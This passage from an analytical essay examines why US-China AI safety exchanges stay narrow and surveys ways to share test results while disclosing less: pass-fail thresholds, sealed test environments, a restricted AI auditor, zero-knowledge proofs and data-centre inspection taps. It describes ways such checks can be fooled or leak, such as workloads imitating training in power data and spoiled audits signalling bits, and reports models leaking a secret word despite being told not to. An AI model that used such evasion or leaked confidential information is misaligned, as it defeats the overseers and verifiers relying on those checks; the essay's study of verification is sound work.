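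He has publicly estimated the size of the American lead, telling an audience in Washington that American AI was three to six months ahead, according to the Miami Herald. In May 2026 he also said that he did not think there would be AI talks if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He evidently thought that a visible lead helped the United States in negotiations. He could still have wanted to hide what unreleased models could do or where American defences were weak.

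Chinese officials and state media have publicly objected more to efforts to contain China than to what safety transparency might expose. In a September essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development and for keeping American limits on China's access to advanced chips. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry responded by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", while the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

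The nearest Chinese parallel to the fear of exposure is in nuclear policy, where officials have long argued that a country with a small arsenal is safer if its enemies do not know exactly what it has. The same reasoning could apply to AI, because detailed test results might show Washington where Chinese models or defences were weakest, though this is an inference from a different field. Chinese officials may also worry about leaks despite the public focus on containment, since a government that feared exposing a weakness would have good reason not to say so.

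The best-known American objections are to restraint in AI development, but governments can exchange information about testing without slowing down. Trump has said that slowing AI development would help China catch up, and Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). RAND's warning against technical cooperation with China is a more direct objection to sharing, but RAND is a research organisation and does not speak for the administration.

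### Other reasons for a narrow exchange

Fear of leaks is one of several possible reasons the announced plans cover incidents and general practices but not test results.

One is ordinary mistrust, which has nothing to do with revealing AI capabilities. A government may doubt that a warning is true, or that anyone will answer when it calls. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told them that the new channel was within easy reach but questioned whether the two countries would use it well.

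Trade may also matter, because the same officials negotiate trade and AI. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the September meetings would cover AI, trade and rare earths, the metals that the United States wants China to keep exporting. Roytburg adds that looser American controls on AI chips were among Xi's main requests. Sedensky (2026), in *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*, notes that the trade truce was due to expire in January. Either government could therefore hold back on AI to gain something elsewhere. China did this with nuclear arms control in July 2024, when it suspended talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

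Domestic politics also limits what American negotiators can offer. On the morning of the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is". Two days earlier he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He later softened his position, telling CBS "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). An emergency channel fits easily with these statements, but a detailed agreement on how to test models before release would look more like the regulation he had criticised.

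The negotiators may also lack the authority to offer much more. Bessent and He are economic officials, and neither runs his country's AI tests. Many of the most revealing results belong to companies, and Lim and Kok report that companies have no part in the proposed channel. Bessent would have to persuade Anthropic, or find a legal way to compel it, before he could promise to hand over its internal evaluations.

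Finally, the dialogue is new, and officials who have met only a few times would probably start with contacts and procedures even if they had nothing to hide. The laboratories that hoped to work with Chinese weapons scientists in the 1990s also planned to begin with easier subjects.

Fear of leaks is a plausible reason for keeping results on unreleased models off the agenda, since those results reveal the most, but no negotiator has publicly given that reason. The influence of trade and domestic politics on these talks is better documented, though reporters can observe both more easily than a government's worries about leaks.

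### A failed deal between OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, had difficulty with a similar exchange even though no rivalry between states was involved. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they had discussed testing each other's models for dangers.

Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that report, describes a legally binding agreement that OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers discussed earlier in 2026. Each company would have used the other's commercial models through the same API as customers. The agreement would have excluded unreleased models, and each company would have promised not to keep the other's data.

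OpenAI and Anthropic reached the contract stage of a deal to test each other's AI but then dropped it "for unknown reasons", according to coverage quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Ehsan, who writes for investors, suggests that each company feared showing its main competitor where its models were weak, or giving it material for distillation. He also suggests that lawyers worried about liability. If a company released a model after a competitor had warned in writing that it was dangerous, people harmed by the model could use the warning in court. These are his guesses, and nobody has published evidence of the actual cause.

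On the reported terms, fear of revealing capabilities is not a very good explanation. Each company could already learn a lot about the other's released models by using them, and the ban on keeping data was meant to limit what testers could take away. In the summer of 2025, each had already run its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both had published their findings. But distillation had become a bigger concern by 2026, and systematic testing could still uncover weaknesses that ordinary use would miss.

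Liability fits the change from an informal exercise to a binding contract somewhat better, but it was a risk in 2025 too. Competition law is another possibility. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a suit in which four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The suit concerns the pace of development rather than testing, and nothing connects it to the failed deal. The companies did not stop cooperating altogether. In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

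The comparison is imperfect because companies, though not military rivals, also have secrets they fear leaking. Still, it shows that an exchange limited to released models can collapse after both sides have done most of the work. A similar failure between Washington and Beijing would not by itself show that either feared for its security. Governments might also have a version of the liability problem. If China warned the United States about an American model and US officials still let the company release it, they would be blamed for any disaster that followed.

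### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Internal documents would be the best evidence, especially negotiating instructions showing what officials removed from an offer and why. Historians have such records for the Cold War, but often waited decades for them. Until similar records on AI appear, the most useful clue is what makes the two governments share more.

| Explanation | What should widen the exchange |
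|---|---|
| Fear of leaks | Methods that reveal less, or a focus on public models |
| Mistrust | Better ways to check what the other side reports |
| Trade disputes | A deal on tariffs, rare earths or chips |
| Domestic politics | Political support for rules on AI |
| Weak mandates | Bringing testing institutes and companies into the talks |

Some of these changes would be hard to interpret. A better way to check reports might reduce mistrust but also expose more secrets, and a trade deal might make both governments generally less suspicious. The effects would be easier to separate if only one thing changed at a time, but that rarely happens in diplomacy. The end of the trade truce in January could still be informative. If the two countries cancelled AI meetings over tariffs, we would learn that trade affects whether they talk, but not why they avoid certain subjects when they do.

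A joint test of a public model would better show whether fear of leaks is what limits cooperation. American and Chinese testers could run published tests on a model that anyone can download, as the international network did with Llama. They would learn almost nothing about each other's unreleased systems, and a published set-up would let them avoid sharing elicitation methods. If both governments agreed to this but refused to run the same tests on an unreleased model, fear of leaks would be the most likely reason. If they refused even the public test, fear of leaks would not easily explain the refusal.

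## Ways of exchanging safety findings that disclose less

Governments that fear leaks can still share safety findings by limiting what they report, when and to whom, or by using technology that lets a rival check a claim without seeing the data behind it. Limits on reporting need no new equipment, so two governments could adopt them immediately.

### Procedural limits

The simplest way to disclose less is to report only whether a model has crossed an agreed threshold. The government in the opening example could say that its model had completed at least 10 of the 20 cyberattack tasks. The rival would still get the warning but would not know how strong a model to prepare for.

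A government can also delay sharing its findings. The AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a six-month-old result understates the current level by a factor of about 2.4. But a rival that knows the trend can correct for the delay, so waiting mainly hides sudden jumps, which the rival most needs to be warned about. Delay is more useful for protecting technical methods, because it preserves the sender's head start.

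Combining several models' results can hide the individual scores, as long as the rival doesn't know most of them already. Suppose a government reports that its five best models averaged 62% on a test. If four are public and the rival finds that they score 50%, 55%, 60% and 65%, it can work out that the fifth scored 80%.

Another option is an intermediary that sees both sides' results and tells each only what it needs to know. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) found that international institutions play a disproportionate role in arms inspections between adversaries, which suggests that an institution's credibility matters. But an intermediary that holds two rivals' secrets is an obvious target for spies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests the two sides could jointly build an "evaluations bot" to run tests that neither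 would trust the other's staff to run. It also proposes anonymous channels for reporting incidents. Anonymity would need several members, because with only two, each would know that the other sent any report it did not write.

International bodies can also promise to keep what they receive confidential. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) that states often withhold evidence of violations to protect intelligence sources or companies, and share more with organisations that can keep secrets. The other members then have to accept the organisation's conclusions without seeing all the evidence.

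Confidentiality helps less when the rival is entitled to the information. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, includes confidentiality duties like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. But the treaty's technical body would pass its information unfiltered to the United States and China, so the duties would protect the two countries' information from everyone else but not from each other.

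| Procedure | Leak it mainly reduces | Assurance it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Level | How far the model is past the threshold |
| Delay | Both, for a time | Early warning |
| Aggregation | Level of each model | Which model is dangerous |
| Intermediary | Both, if it keeps secrets | Direct access to the evidence |
| Confidential handling | Both, to outsiders | Outside scrutiny |

### How much a yes-or-no answer reveals

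A yes-or-no answer gives a rival at most one bit of information, and less if the rival already thought one answer more likely. If the rival was already 90% sure that the model would pass, the answer gives it about 0.47 bits on average. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, so it can give up to log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits.

However, a rival that can keep choosing new thresholds can work out the score from pass-or-fail reports. Each well-chosen question roughly halves the remaining range, so seven questions can identify one score among 128 (2⁷) possibilities. Here is how a rival could find a score of 72.

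| Is the score at least... | Answer | Scores still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 51? | Yes | 51–100 |
| 76? | No | 51–75 |
| 64? | Yes | 64–75 |
| 70? | Yes | 70–75 |
| 73? | No | 70–72 |
| 71? | Yes | 71–72 |
| 72? | Yes | 72 |

Governments can prevent this by fixing the thresholds in advance. With thresholds at 20, 40, 60 and 80, the rival learns only which of five bands the score falls into, at most 2.3 bits of information.

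Even fixed thresholds reveal more when there are many tests, because a model's results on different tests tend to be correlated. If a model passes four tests of increasing difficulty and fails the next three, a rival can estimate its general capability fairly well. Repeating the tests also shows roughly how fast the developer is progressing. A limit on disclosure therefore has to cover all the tests together, for as long as the exchange lasts.

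### Tests in a sealed environment

Confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips, keeps data secret from the machine's owner even while a program is using that data. It could let one side test the other's model without seeing the model itself or revealing the tests.

The two sides first agree on a test program and inspect its code. The chip then produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it has loaded. After checking the attestation, the developer sends in its encrypted model and the tester sends in its encrypted questions. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed result.

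*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. They showed how organisations could inspect a program together and then run it on private data from each of them. This protects the tester as well as the developer. Test questions about biological weapons may themselves contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that saw them could train its model to pass the test.

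A sealed test is particularly good at preventing know-how leaks, because the prompts and tools can stay inside along with the model. The released score still reveals the model's capability level. Sealing the test also makes the score harder to interpret, since testers often need to read a model's answers to see whether it lacked the ability, refused the task or was confused by the set-up.

The main weakness of confidential computing is the hardware. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, users have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer. The technology usually offers limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and current versions are typically unsuitable for running the largest models at scale. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models but would not count on it to withstand a determined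 attack by the United States or China.

A developer could also submit a weaker model than the one it is supposed to be testing. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) predicts that basic methods of confirming a model's identity will be available soon, but says evaluators are still struggling to keep up with AI capabilities. If a test is poor, running it in a secure environment will not make its results informative.

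### An AI auditor that can give only four answers

Some questions about a developer's safety work need judgement rather than a score, such as whether its software contains the safeguards it has described. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes putting an AI auditor in a sealed environment with the developer's private files. The other side can ask the auditor questions, but a simple filter blocks every reply except "true", "false", "unsure" and "error".

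Rowstron tested a prototype on software from 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. The auditor checked five properties of each program, such as whether it implemented the system described in the paper. The auditor could tell when Rowstron had paired a paper with the wrong program. But the prototype sent information to an outside company's AI model, so the developer would have to trust that company too.

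With four possible answers, each reply carries at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions can reveal no more than 80 bits. This makes it infeasible to extract a model's weights or a 256-bit encryption key. But 80 bits could hold exact scores for 12 tests, each scored from 0 to 100. Even if the auditor answered only "true" or "false", a rival could find five scores using seven questions each. A question limit therefore protects a developer's know-how much better than its capability level, which takes very little information to convey.

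Restricting the auditor to fixed answers still seems wise, because AI models tend to leak secrets when they write freely. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and had them write stories. A guesser choosing between two words after reading a story by Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 328 of 420 trials (78%). Short outputs did not leak the secret. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), eight models refused all 160 direct requests for a secret number, but their ordinary outputs still contained information about it. An AI intermediary that wrote summaries for two governments could leak secrets in the same way without either noticing.

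### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Scientific American gives the example of proving that you know the solution to a sudoku puzzle without giving any of it away.

To use this method on a test result, a developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, a kind of fingerprint that prevents it from substituting another model later. The developer then runs the model on the test questions and computes a proof that the answers came from the committed model. The other side can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the developer's chips. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes similar proofs for training, which can show that a developer carried out each step on the data it committed to.

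Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's output take a lot of computation. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a MIRI working paper, cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one AI chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of tokens, proving one attempt at a hacking task in which an AI agent processed a million tokens would take about four and a half days. Cankaya estimates that proofs for a model 100 times larger would take about ten times as long. For a model that size, proving one attempt at each of 20 such tasks would take 100 chips about nine days.

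That may be acceptable for an occasional exchange between governments, and proofs are getting faster. The AViD workshop report says that real-time proofs for leading models are becoming plausible in the coming years.

Proofs could also leak know-how. Standard systems hide a model's weights but require the developer to reveal its architecture, such as the number of layers. Cankaya mentions a method that reveals only a model's approximate size, but its creators designed it for an older type of image-recognition model.

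Some results also can't be verified by computation alone. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an AI-designed drug, whose properties a partner can confirm only through a laboratory test. A proof could show that a model produced certain instructions for making a pathogen, but not that the instructions would work. Such proofs are much better suited to hacking exercises that a computer can grade.

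Even a perfect proof can come with revealing details. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial AI services, lists what its proofs do not hide, including the length of the model's hidden reasoning, the timing of its output, and when the company updated the model. A rival could use the update dates to follow a developer's release schedule.

### Controlling what leaves a data centre

Cankaya's own design is for two rival states that have agreed on rules for AI and want to check each other's data centres. It works with existing AI hardware and assumes neither state will trust the other's chips. The process has six steps.

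1. The inspecting state installs taps on the network cables of groups of AI servers. Each tap converts the passing data into hashes, which are short codes that identify data without revealing it, and only the hashes leave the building.
2. The inspected state receives a copy of the tap's output and calculates the hashes itself, to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else. It keeps the original data.
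3. Later, the inspecting state picks some hashes at random. The inspected state must supply the matching data to a sealed audit environment inside the data centre. If it altered the data, the hashes would no longer match.
4. At least three sets of computers, one trusted by each state and one by a third party, repeat the original computation and check whether it followed the rules.
5. The computers compare their conclusions, and no result leaves unless they agree.
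6. The inspected state's equipment retransmits the result, which removes any signals hidden in its timing or in the light that carries it. The inspecting state checks a copy to make sure the result is unchanged.

The only parts both states must trust are simple ones with no computing logic, such as glass fibres that split a beam of light. Cankaya explains that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics both sides could trust, and failed with anything more complex than extremely simple chips.

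Checking a random sample of records keeps the cost down. If n records are chosen at random and a share p of all records contains violations, the probability of catching at least one violation is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 records, an inspector has a 95% chance of catching a state with violations in 1% of its records. The number of records needed does not depend on the size of the data centre. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

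The design could also handle test results, since one rule Cankaya considers is that a model must pass a standard set of evaluations before use. The states would learn that the model had passed without receiving the model itself or its answers.

Even if everything else works, the inspecting state's computers could still leak information. They process secret data in the audit environment and could be programmed to send a signal by giving a wrong answer, which would block the result. Cankaya says that each such fault can leak one bit and proposes a limit on how many the two sides will tolerate. But the choice of which audits to spoil also carries information. With a limit of five faults in 1,000 audits, about 8 trillion patterns would be possible, enough to convey roughly 43 bits. That is tiny compared with a model's weights but enough for six exact test scores.

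Nobody has built the full system. Cankaya has shown on a small model that auditors can reproduce an AI computation exactly, which they must do to check it. Others have built a network device that removes hidden signals and tested early methods of wiping a machine's memory. Open problems include installing and powering the equipment securely, and stopping the inspected state from smuggling data past the taps by radio or through the power lines.

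### Whether technology can protect the secrets

Researchers at Oxford and elsewhere are optimistic about such methods. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about AI in data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. The researchers deliberately assume difficult conditions, including that the data centres do secret military and intelligence work.

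One proposal combines cryptographic commitments with a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The inspected state would bring its data there for checking, and only the result would come out. Cankaya prefers to keep secret data inside the inspected state's own buildings. That avoids moving the data but requires more audit environments, each of which could leak.

In his 2026 article, Harack argues that using software for inspections can be safer than using people. Human inspectors remember whatever they see, but both sides can examine a program in advance and confirm that it transmits only what the inspection requires.

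Harack and colleagues at Oxford make a stronger case for monitoring than for exchanging findings. They think states can already share knowledge about AI risks verifiably, but only if the sender considers the risk of misuse tolerable. Private computation can hide how a government obtained a finding, but it cannot control what the recipient does with the finding.

Daley accepts that these tools can limit what a particular exchange reveals, but objects that a rival can learn more by combining the results with other information. Suppose a state sends a one-word message for each large training run, confirming that the run followed the rules. The messages reveal nothing about the models, but a year of them would show how often the state trains large models. A rival could compare the dates with satellite images, electricity use, hiring and research papers to estimate when the next model would be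 ready.

Daley argues that this creates a feedback loop. As better analysis makes states share less, their rivals doubt their compliance more, and domestic opponents use that doubt to demand stricter checks. Those checks require more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid of spying. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

Physical signals from computers could help inspectors identify AI training, but researchers have also used signals of this kind to recover the architecture and weights of AI models, according to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). Less detailed measurements disclose less but are easier to fool. In one experiment in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a system that measured only electricity use classified all five non-training workloads as training. Some of these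 workloads imitated the rhythm of training, and no analysis of the power data alone could distinguish a perfect imitation from real training.

But the loop occurs only if a state that provides less data also provides less assurance, and sealed tests and zero-knowledge proofs are meant to weaken that connection. Fixed reporting dates would also help in the training example. If each state reported every three months, whether or not it had trained a large model, the messages would no longer reveal when each run took place, though warnings would arrive later. Daley does not measure how strong the loop is, and nobody can until states try such an agreement.

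### Filterability

Daley proposes a design requirement he calls filterability. An inspection system is filterable if it can separate the claim about compliance from the secrets around it, and if the inspected side can check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. Inspectors cannot meet this requirement just by promising to ignore what they should not have seen.

Cankaya's design is meant to meet this requirement by showing the inspected state a copy of everything that leaves. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a working prototype of a similar idea, a system that had to declare each disclosure to the user, including the exact text and the reason. When the researchers captured what the system sent to an outside recipient, the contents matched the declarations. The prototype lets a user check what the system discloses, but not what the recipient can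 infer from it.

Proving that a system never discloses too much is harder than finding a case where it does. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) distinguishes between finding one question that makes an AI model leak and certifying that no question within a defined range makes it leak beyond a set limit. Testers can do the first, but if they find no leak, they may have missed a question that would cause one.

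Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) explains that some warhead measurements contain so much data that it is hard to prove none of it is sensitive. Inspection systems can place an information barrier between the measurement and the inspector, who sees only whether the warhead passed. This works best when the inspection answers a narrow question that both sides agreed on beforehand.

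Daley cites a study that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he considers it an open question whether a whole inspection system could be filterable against a hostile state. He recommends testing such systems against repeated questions and attempts to combine their output with other data, and limiting how long anyone can keep the data. Even then, he expects filterability to slow the feedback loop rather than end it.

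### What no design hides

With every method discussed here, the rival still learns that an exchange took place. If a government suddenly asks for a joint test of hacking abilities, the rival may guess that one of its models has done something alarming. Holding exchanges on a fixed schedule would make their timing less revealing.

Refusing a test can also reveal information. Suppose a state would refuse a test 60% of the time if its model had a dangerous ability and 20% of the time if it did not. A rival that thought the two cases equally likely would raise its estimate of the probability that the model had the ability from 50% to 75% after a refusal. In Coe and Vaynman's model, states refuse inspections for reasons unrelated to cheating. A government that routinely declined certain tests would reveal less by declining again.

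Finally, the two governments have to agree on what to test. A sealed environment can hide the individual questions but not their subject, which may still reveal what a government fears. The two sides could hide this by always running the same broad set of tests, but they would then also reveal results on subjects that neither had a particular reason to ask about.
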